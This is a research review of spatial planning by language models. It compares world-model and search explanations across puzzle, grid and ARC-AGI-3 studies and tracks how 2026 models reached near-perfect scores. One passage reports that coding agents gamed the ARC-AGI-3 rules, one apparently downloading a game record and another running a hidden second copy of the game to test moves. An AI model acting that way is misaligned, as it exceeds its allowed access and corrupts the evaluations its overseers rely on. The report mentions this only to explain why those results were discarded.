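Only the 6, 7 and 8 are out of place on this board. The legal moves are to slide the 3, 5 or 8, and each takes that tile further from where it belongs. In the one-move set-up, the model is prompted for the move "that makes the most progress toward the goal", but no move here makes progress as measured by the tiles' distances. To choose well, the model has to look many moves ahead, and then find the same plan again in the next call. When GPT-5-mini could write several moves at a time, it reached the goal 13 moves after this board, with one illegal move and a restart on the way.

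The prompt told the models not to undo their previous move, but Schepanowski and Ling take it to forbid repeating moves and so treat the loops as especially significant. A model can return to the same board without undoing a move by moving the space around a two-by-two block three times, which takes 12 moves, and it had no record that would reveal the repetition. Shorter loops do require undoing a move, so those would be failures to follow the prompt.

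The rules also made it hard to correct a mistake. After a wrong move, the best next move is often to undo it, but the prompt prohibited this, and a repeated board ended the run. A model that picked a good move 90% of the time would pick 20 good moves in a row only 12% of the time.

Missing memory does not fully explain the result. A model that found a shortest solution in every call and gave the first move of it would finish within 31 calls without remembering anything, because each call would bring the puzzle one move closer to being solved. GPT-5-Thinking can reason before it gives its one-number answer, so in principle it could have done this. None of the models can have found shortest solutions reliably. Finding a shortest solution is much harder than finding some solution, which GPT-5-Thinking had done for 15 of the 50 puzzles.

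The drop from 30% to zero also exaggerates the harm. The one-move prompt contained no examples of search and resembled the plain prompt, with which GPT-5-Thinking had solved only about four puzzles.

Another part of the study supplied the correct board but let the models keep writing whole plans. When an attempt failed, the model could try again up to three times, starting from the last valid board. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68% when it was also given the search examples, a description of each error and the length of the shortest solution. Gemini's rose from 2% to 18% with only the valid board and the extra attempts. These gains may come partly from the extra attempts, but they suggest that a correct board helps a model that can also plan several moves at once.

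GPT-5-Thinking's successful runs averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough. Each of these runs took about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

### Separating the state from the history

The 8-puzzle study changed the state and the memory together. *LUMINA* (2026), which tests language-model agents on multi-turn tasks, separates the two. The researchers can supply help with planning, supply the current state, or delete earlier steps from the prompt. Deleting the history is reasonable only when the agent gets the state some other way, which leaves three arrangements of state and history, or six conditions when each is run with and without planning help. The one-move 8-puzzle resembles only one of these conditions, since it supplies the state, removes almost all the history and gives no planning help.

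Another difficulty is that adding text to a prompt may change a model's behaviour, whatever the text is about. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes controls for this in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It compares relevant facts about the state with statements whose details are random but legal, and with other text of the same length. A separate experiment supplies facts from the true state of the game throughout each attempt.

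An outside world model can also simulate the results of possible actions. The agents in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) could use such a simulator, but they hesitated, analysed too much and misinterpreted its results. They had no guidance on which futures to simulate or how to choose between them, so they still had to supply the search themselves. Their difficulties fit the missing-search view, although misreading a simulation is also a failure to track which events have really happened.

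### Writing a program instead of a plan

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues gave models much more help by asking them to write a computer program that plans GRASP routes. This raised o3-mini's average from −1.03 to 0.16, although part of the gain may have come from avoiding trips that lose energy.

They also tried a smaller change that bears on state tracking, in which o3-mini planned the first part of a route, received the updated grid, and planned the rest. The average fell to −1.91, although the update should have helped if losing track of the grid had been the main problem. The agent may have ended the first part badly placed because o3-mini planned it without considering the return journey. The same procedure did help on a task in which the agent must unlock a door with a key and pick up a box behind it, raising the average reward from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 1.

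Two programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro show what the code contributes. Both store the grid, update the agent's position after every move and use breadth-first search to find the shortest path between two cells. The first program fetches one unit of energy at a time, always choosing the unit with the shortest round trip. It also fails to distinguish the energy a move consumes from the number of actions the move uses, so it miscalculates how far the agent can go.

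To improve the programs, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues ran each one on a set of training problems, showed the model the three worst results and asked for a revision. They repeated this until the average score stopped rising. Gemini's revised program treats the two limits separately, collects several units per trip, and sets out only if the trip will bring in more energy than it uses.

The table shows average scores for problems with randomly placed energy.

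| Model | First program, no step cost | Revised program, no step cost | First program, 0.3 per step | Revised program, 0.3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.24 | 6.06 | −2.16 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | 5.75 | 5.68 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| o1 | 3.84 | 5.75 | −1.59 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.25 | 5.42 | −1.61 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.68 | 3.84 | −0.72 | −0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1.64 | 2.16 | −4.36 | −2.90 |

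Gemini's first program combined a sound search for paths with a faulty transition rule. The revision corrected the rule but also improved the search, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed to the rise from 1.24 to 6.06.

The same problem affects the whole comparison between programs and direct plans. A program tracks the exact state, applies the rule without error, keeps everything in memory and searches as far as it was written to. It also receives the grid as an array instead of a drawing. Code therefore belongs in the bottom-right cell, where good results are consistent with every view.

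Writing the program still requires some knowledge. o3-mini's first attempt scored 5.75 without a step cost, so the model could write down the rules and a workable planning method. Its poor direct plans must have come mainly from trouble applying them to a particular grid. GPT-4o's programs were much weaker and failed every time on the other three grid tasks, even after revision.

Two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, may have arrived at the same planning method. The scores for o1's revised program match those for o3-mini's first program in every condition, including the standard deviations. Unless this is a copying error, the two programs probably chose equally good routes on every problem. These scores measure the algorithm a model wrote, so they are little evidence of how the model would choose a route without running a program.

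Giving models an outline of a search did not reliably help. When the researchers gave them the greedy baseline as pseudocode to extend, o3-mini's program scored 1.36 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the baseline, but o1's fell to −0.64.

A ready-made solver comes closer to supplying search alone. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on simplified Sokoban puzzles and found that performance declined once a solution needed more than 25 moves. They then gave the models tools that read, check and solve problems in the planning language PDDL. The solver does the searching, but the model must first describe the puzzle correctly.

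The improvement was modest, and Monti and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture may limit them. There may be a simpler explanation, because a solver should have little difficulty with such puzzles if the description is right. Many of the remaining failures probably arose when the models wrote the description or used the tools. If so, the models' account of the puzzle was wrong, as the missing-world-model view predicts for the top-right condition.

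### Learning to write out a search

Experimenters can also supply search through training. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama-3-8B on 50,000 text grids no larger than 10×10 and tested them on grids of up to 20×20. The prompt listed the coordinates of the start, goal, walls and pits, and every grid had exactly one valid path.

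Some models learned to give only the route, and others to write out the cells along it first. A third group learned to write what Kim and colleagues call a cognitive map. The most successful version of this map starts at the goal and lists the neighbouring cells, including blocked ones. It then lists the neighbours of the usable cells, and so on until it reaches the start, and then traces the route forwards.

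This report calls this a breadth-first search in writing. Kim and colleagues compared it with a model trained to carry out depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can and backs up when it gets stuck. That model searched by moving through the grid. The comparison is therefore between a model that searches before moving and one that searches while moving.

In the first setup, the model gave its whole route in one answer. In the second, it made one move at a time, and after each move the environment reported the model's position and which moves would not lead straight into a wall or pit. The table gives the percentage of test grids solved.

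| What the model learned to write | Whole route at once | One move at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the route | 19.0 | 32.1 |
| The cells along the route, then the route | 26.5 | 28.7 |
| A written search, with dead ends marked | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| A written search, with dead ends unmarked | 76.5 | 72.4 |
| Depth-first search by moving | – | 94.5 |

The first and third rows nearly fill in the two-by-two table for a single language model. Reports from the environment supply part of a world model, and training on written searches supplies a search. The reports alone raised success by 13 percentage points, and the training alone raised it by 51.5 points. With both, the model solved 88.5% of the grids.

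Search clearly mattered more here, but training on the written searches could have improved the model's world model too, because writing a search requires it to predict where each move leads. The text also gives the model a record of the cells it has already considered. That record seems essential, because success on whole routes fell below 30% when Kim and colleagues left the rejected moves out of the training text. The two columns are also not strictly comparable, because a whole route had to be the shortest one, while an agent that moved step by step could take up to 200 moves.

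Depth-first search reached the goal more often than the best written search, but it took far longer routes. When the shortest path was *n* moves, the number of moves depth-first search took grew roughly as *n*², while the model with the written search took close to *n*. The extra moves come from dead ends. Suppose a dead end about *n* cells long opens off every cell of the correct path. An agent that tries half of them walks in and out of *n*/2 dead ends at 2*n* moves each, which adds *n*² moves. GRASP's limit of 20 steps would not allow an agent to make that many moves.

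Examples in the prompt did not have the same effect as training. GPT-4o solved at most 1% of a sample of 100 grids, whatever the examples showed. o1 solved 38% when the prompt included four examples of plain answers, but only 10% when it included four examples of written searches. A model that already has its own way of reasoning may do worse when it has to imitate another.

### Earlier attempts to add search

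This line of work began before reasoning models were common. Searchformer, a network from 2024, was trained to imitate records of A*, a search procedure that explores the most promising positions first. Stream of Search, from the same year, used records that included wrong turns and backtracking. Both are based on the idea that a network that has seen only finished routes has had no chance to learn how they were found.

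Hao and colleagues left the search to a program instead. Their system used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries series of actions and returns most often to the most promising ones, and the language model predicted what each action would do. This is the clearest example of the top-right condition, since the language model still has to provide the world model.

Kim and colleagues found that ordinary language models on their grids were so confident about certain directions that they proposed few alternatives, so the search program had little to compare. An outside search can therefore fail even if the model's predictions are accurate, because it also depends on the model to suggest moves.

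Reasoning models now do much of this work without a program to direct them. They generate and compare routes in their written reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on MazeBench. Experiments that add search to current models therefore add it to models that already do some searching.

### Planners with a separate world model

Two 2026 studies have cleaner designs, but they test camera-based planners like those described earlier, not language models. In these planners, a learned network predicts outcomes and a separate program searches, so researchers can replace either part without changing the other.

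In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned predictions with the simulator's true dynamics and kept the same search and amount of computing. They also built a planner that kept the learned predictions but had better guidance about which actions to try, mainly because it started its search from a similar human or scripted demonstration. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at crossing between two rooms and at pushing a cube to a target.

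| Planner | Two-Room | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictions, ordinary search | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| True dynamics, ordinary search | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| Learned predictions, guided search | 99.2 | 94.7 |

When planning used the true dynamics, success fell slightly on Two-Room but rose by more than ten points on the cube task, so Gao and colleagues' statement that it "barely improves" is fair only for Two-Room. Better guidance helped more than the true dynamics on both tasks, but the guided planner also used a different score to rank actions, so its gains did not come from the search alone.

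The ordinary search considers 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this 30 times. When it used the true dynamics, it failed 87 times on Two-Room and 139 times on the cube task. In 86 of the Two-Room failures and 127 of the cube failures, neither of the two recorded sets of candidates contained a sequence that would have reached the goal.

A simple calculation shows why perfect predictions cannot solve this problem. If a share *v* of all possible series reach the goal, and the program draws *N* of them independently, the chance that it draws at least one good series is

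1 − (1 − v)^N.

With 9,000 randomly drawn candidates and one good series in every 100,000, the chance of drawing at least one good series is about 9%. This chance does not depend on the accuracy of the world model. A real planner does better than random drawing because it learns from each round, but it can only refine what it has already tried.

That refinement leaves some doubt about the cause of the failures. Since the program concentrates on candidates with good scores, a misleading score could steer it away from the solution, and the final set would again contain no good candidates. Gao and colleagues report that the score almost always ranked a good candidate first when there was one, but this doesn't show whether the score misled the search when it found none.

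Jia and colleagues closed this gap with the known-solution test described earlier. They traced most failures on the block-pushing task, PushT, to search and those on Metaworld to scoring. If they are right about the causes, adding good candidates should help only with search failures.

They tested this by adding action sequences from demonstrations to the planner's final candidates. On 96 new PushT episodes, the number of successes rose from 62 to 78 with one world model and from 68 to 82 with another. They had attributed all 30 repaired failures to search, and none of the ten failures they had attributed to scoring improved. On Metaworld, one planner chose a demonstration in one of 112 tasks, and the other never did.

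An error in the predictions also explains why more search can be useless. Write the score of a series *a* as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a),

where c_real is the score it would get from its real outcome, ε is the error caused by the world model, and lower scores are better. The planner picks the lowest c, so it favours series whose errors happen to flatter them. If the candidates are about equally good in reality and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen series looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N). For 9,000 candidates, that is 4.3σ. Searching four times as many raises it to 4.6σ without finding a better series.

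In the most direct test, Jia and colleagues kept the tasks and the search the same but stored the world model's numbers with less and less precision, which made its predictions worse. The next table shows the results for one of their two models. Success is measured for a search that started from demonstrations.

| Precision of the world model | Failures due to scoring | Successes in 96 new episodes |
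|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 |

Copying the average of several similar demonstrations, without using the world model, succeeded in 53 episodes. Below 6 bits, planning with the world model therefore succeeded less often than copying. The second model withstood a greater loss of precision but showed the same pattern by 3 bits.

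The same planner can therefore fail for either reason. Changing the task can also change the reason. Doubling the distance to the goal turned half of one model's PushT failures into scoring failures. A language model's short and long routes could likewise fail for different reasons, in which case a single diagnosis for all its bad routes would be wrong.

### The table with results

The results fit into the original table. The image-based planners in *IMWM* always have some world model and some search, so for them the rows compare learned predictions with true dynamics, and the columns compare ordinary search with guided search.

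| | Without an outside search | With an outside search |
|---|---|---|
| Without an outside world model | Text grids: 19%. 8-puzzle: 30% at best. GRASP: −1.03. Image-based planners: 88% and 66% | Text grids: 71%. Sokoban with a solver: modest gains. Image-based planners: 99% and 95% |
| With an outside world model | Text grids: 32%. 8-puzzle: 0%. Image-based planners: 86% and 77% | Text grids: 89%, or 95% with depth-first search. GRASP: 0.16 |

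Adding search helped more than adding a world model in both the text grids and the image-based planners, which favours the missing-search view for those systems. The Sokoban result favours the missing-world-model view, as do the Metaworld failures, where the planner ranked bad actions above a known solution.

The bottom-left cell of the table contains the weakest evidence about language models. The text-grid agents learned only which moves were open from their current position, and the 8-puzzle models got the correct board but lost their notes. By comparison, GPT-4.1 did much better in Park and colleagues' experiment when a program supplied a map of the explored cells and a list of those still unvisited. A correct description of the current state seems to help a language model much more when the model also gets a record of what it has left to try.

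## How models went from failing to solving interactive grid games in 2026

In March 2026, the strongest language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that people can solve without instructions. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Between those dates, developers released much stronger models, the software around them began to keep their reasoning from one move to the next, and researchers built agents that write programs while they play.

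The changes overlapped, so the rise in scores does not show how much each one contributed. But a few tests changed only the memory or the tools and kept the same model and games. Preserving the model's reasoning and history raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 25 percentage points and that of GPT-6 Astra by at least 35. Requiring an agent to write the game's rules as a program made a much smaller difference.

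### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes games played on a 64×64 grid in which each cell has one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules that the player should have learned by then.

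The main difference from GRASP is that GRASP's prompt included the rules and the goal. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover both by acting, so it starts without a transition rule (T in the earlier formula) or a measure of success (V). A move that brings it no closer to winning can still be useful if it reveals what a key does. ARC-AGI-3 is easier in another respect, because the player sees the new grid after every action, whereas GRASP's models had to write 20 actions without seeing any of the results.

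The score compares the number of actions a model uses on each completed level with a human baseline, so redundant steps lower it. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, from tests with about 500 members of the public. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason or run programs for any length of time without lowering its score. To get 100%, it must match the baseline on every level, and using fewer actions than the baseline on one level does not offset extra actions on another.

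ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps the others for testing. It regards the public games as an easier demonstration set, and models may have been trained on them. Scores on the public set are therefore not comparable with scores on the "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize uses for its official results.

### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff studied 160 of the two models' runs on public games to find out why the scores were so low. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three kinds of failure but did not count how often each occurred.

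The models' most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus had identified by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour to reproduce a target picture. Models also mistook games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. In the third kind of failure, a model completed a level without working out why its actions had succeeded.

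Opus and GPT-5.5 failed at the game ka59 in different ways. The game has two characters and two target outlines. Opus wrongly inferred that a click teleported the active character, but the first level was easy enough to complete despite this mistake, and Opus finished it in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing. Opus instead concluded that it had to click each target to fill it, never recovered, and scored 2.04% on the game. GPT-5.5 correctly identified both targets and the option to switch to the second character, but it never settled on a plan that used this information.

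Opus had a faulty world model of ka59. Comparing more plans would not have helped, because Opus would have mispredicted the effect of every click. GPT-5.5 had at least part of a correct world model but did not turn it into a plan. Mistaking a game for Breakout is also a world-model failure. It resembles the learned shortcuts described earlier, since a superficial likeness triggers a familiar way of playing.

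The failure in cd82 is harder to classify. Opus was right about what each key did, but it did not work out the goal or a plan that combined the two actions. ARC Prize calls this a "false world model". This report defines a world model as covering the layout and the effects of actions, so by that definition the failure was mostly outside the world model.

According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed its observations into a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress them at all. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then drifted between comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal tests, so its runs here used a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. It may have behaved somewhat differently in the scored runs.

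### Reasoning lost between moves

A model might also drop a correct idea because it no longer has access to the reasoning that led to it. In July, OpenAI's staff found this happening in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The cause was the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its notes and executes its actions.

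The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A 64×64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within that limit. After 100 moves, the model could no longer see the results of more than half of them.

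OpenAI's researchers switched on two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and *compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time reasoning before each action because it no longer had to work out the game again.

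This supports the view that memory and test conditions cause many failures. The new settings gave the model no information about the rules and did not compare plans for it, so the improvement came from better access to its own earlier work. The result does not show which part of that work mattered most. A model has to rebuild its world model before every move if it forgets the rules, and has to repeat its search if it forgets its plan.

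Even with better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 48%, OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that a standard set-up without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard set-up compares models with the same limited memory, while OpenAI's measures what its model can do with the memory it was trained to use.

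ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

### Writing the rules as a program

Other researchers had already raised scores by giving models tools. In May, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an agent that writes its theory of each game as a Python program. The system runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can edit files and execute code.

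The agent works in a loop:

1. It takes some actions and records the resulting grids.
2. It writes a program that reconstructs the state of the game, applies the supposed rules and draws the grid that should result.
3. A checking program replays all the recorded actions and compares the predicted grids with the real ones, cell by cell. If they differ, the agent revises its rules.
4. A planner looks for a series of actions that completes the level inside the program.
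5. Another program carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the real grid differs from the predicted one.

Only steps 1 and 5 use actions in the game, so the agent can test thousands of plans in its program without affecting its score.

Passing the check does not prove that the rules are right. Suppose a block has one empty cell to its right and then a wall. The agent presses a key and the block moves one cell. A program in which blocks move one cell at a time predicts this grid, but so does a program in which blocks slide until they hit something. The agent can tell them apart only by pressing the key where the block has more room. A good player therefore has to choose some actions to test its rules.

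With GPT-5.4, the agent solved 8 of the 25 public games and scored 41.29%. With GPT-5.5, it solved 15 and scored 58.12%. GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43% came from the semi-private games, so the difference between that score and 58.12% doesn't measure what the program contributed.

Rodionov discarded results from earlier versions of the set-up because agents had found ways around the rules. One appears to have downloaded a record of the game from the internet. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that did not count. That copy would have given the agent a perfect world model without having to learn one.

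By the end of July, several agents of this type had almost perfect scores on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report about 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of up to 100%. It also lists an agent that builds checked Python files for each game's state, rules and planning but scored only 19.8%, so writing a program does not guarantee a high score.

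Good results from these agents are consistent with every view of why language models plan badly in space, because the code provides both a world model and a search. The same was true of the programs that planned GRASP routes.

### Rodionov's four agents

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Rodionov built four versions of the agent, each adding one requirement to the previous one, and reported the results in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve…* (2026).

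- The *textual* agent had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The *executable* agent also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, and code for planning in it.
- The *simplification* agent also received regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
- The *verification* agent also received templates and checking programs, and had to reproduce every recorded grid exactly.

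Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows their average scores.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

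The choice of model and effort affected the score most. Averaged over the four agents, the score rose from 34.4 in the weakest setting to 72.5 in the strongest, a gain of 38 points. Requiring a program lowered the score by an average of 1.8 points, the prompts to simplify raised it by 4.0, and verification raised it by another 4.5.

Chance could explain some of these smaller differences, because each agent played each game only once per setting. In the strongest setting, the verification agent scored 4.76 on a game where it had scored 100 in a weaker setting. A change of that size in one game moves the average of 25 games by 3.8 points. But the verification agent came first in all four settings, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the agents were equally good and the settings independent. It probably has a real advantage, though the templates and extra programs may account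 for part of it.

To gain that advantage, the verification agent used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual agent, after weighting tokens by price.

Rodionov compared ways of keeping a world model and found that a written description was nearly as good as a permanent program. The study does not show that agents can manage without a world model, since even the textual agent had to describe the rules in writing. That agent could also run Python, so it could write a short search program at any time and then discard it.

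The results also show that a model from before the 160-run analysis could solve one of the games that had produced the earlier failures, provided it had code, files and an uninterrupted conversation. Opus 4.7 scored 0% on cd82, the game with the paint container. GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-5.5, completed all six levels of that game in seven of the eight combinations of agent and effort.

Rodionov later ran updated versions of the textual and verification agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. His runs and OpenAI's tests give four results for this model on the same public games, all at maximum reasoning effort.

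| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| Coding agent with a written description of the rules | 96.0 |
| Coding agent with a program and verification | 98.8 |

The largest increase, from 38.3 to 96.0, came with the coding agent, Codex. Codex also uses retained reasoning and compaction, so the increase probably came from its other features, including code, lasting files and prompts to continue after a failure. Nobody has tested these separately. Code would help with both suspected faults, since a model can use it to read the grid exactly and search for a plan.

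Both coding agents completed all 183 levels. The textual agent used 10,111 actions and the verification agent 7,758, compared with 17,135 for the human baselines. At the next lower effort setting, the verification agent still solved every level, while the textual agent left five unsolved.

Because GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, it may have seen solutions in training. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance. These scores therefore show only that the agents had mastered the public games.

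More checking did not always prevent wasted moves. In a set of runs that Rodionov excluded after a computer restarted, the verification agent used 1,008 actions on a first level that takes people 61. Rodionov responded by prompting agents that had lost a level after many actions to consider what they might have overlooked. The average score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8 to 82.0, though a faster connection to the game may also have contributed.

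### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the semi-private games, which its developers could not have studied as they could the public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
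| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Effort made little difference when the harness preserved Astra's reasoning state, but a large difference when only its notes carried over, perhaps because Astra then had to work out part of the game again on each move. Preserving the state also made the runs cheaper, cutting the cost at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000.

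In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points. Access to the rest of the earlier conversation probably explains much of that gain.

In its notes, Astra invented a code-like shorthand for each game. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Other notes listed what each control did, or gave a plan as an ordered series of changes to coloured parts of a mechanism. The models in GRASP had to keep track of much the same things.

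Such notes are a written world model with plans attached, and they affected Astra's play. In the notes-only condition, Astra could use what it had learned about the rules only through the notes, and it still scored 62.7%. It did much better with its full state, so the notes evidently left out a good deal.

In another test, Astra could write and run code. It built a set of programs for each game, including search procedures and models of the game's state. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to the procedure Rodionov had imposed on weaker models.

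### Fewer steps than people

Astra's action counts are the best evidence that the wasteful play of older models has largely disappeared in these games. At maximum effort with its reasoning state preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Its routes may still have been longer than necessary. The human baseline includes the moves people made while working out the rules, so a player could beat it comfortably and still take an indirect route. Comparing the routes with the shortest solution to each level would test search more directly.

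ARC Prize found that once a strong model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. The finding favours the missing-world-model view for these games. If the main problem had been a lack of search, we would expect models that understood the rules to finish levels by long, clumsy routes.

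The point applies less well to other tasks. ARC-AGI-3's designers made the rules hard to discover, and people can solve most of the games within a few minutes. Such levels may not need much search once the player knows the rules, unlike a difficult Sokoban puzzle.

### What changed between spring and December

By late 2026, models from three companies had reached or come close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not name the harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, gives separate scores for the Standard harness.

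| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 comes from ARC Prize's list and must reflect a set-up other than the Standard harness, where it scored 81.2. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first when models have to rely on their notes, but GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first when they keep their full state. The Standard harness therefore partly measures how well a model decides what to write down.

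Memory cannot explain the whole improvement since spring. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models without preserving their reasoning, their scores on the semi-private set rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The harness may have changed a little over those months, but the models must have become much better at learning the games.

It is less clear what the models became better at. They may read grids more accurately, form better theories, search more thoroughly or take better notes, any of which could raise their scores. They may also have been trained on similar games. ARC Prize believes that models were trained on data resembling its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or by design. In one test, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour numbering, which the prompt had not mentioned. ARC Prize designed the new private games to differ from the public ones,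 which makes training on similar games less useful, but training on many invented games could still teach a model a general method for discovering rules.

Smaller models still need a lot of help. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and the best DeepSeek model scored 5.81%. The winner of ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-3 contest, where entries run offline on limited hardware, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

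Results from the competition entries conflict on whether tools help. The team that led in June used a small open model that played by writing Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model, and that its gains came from better base models and from showing it images as well as text. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later system that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable programs. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, but it also used reinforcement learning and many engineering improvements, and Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible for the score.
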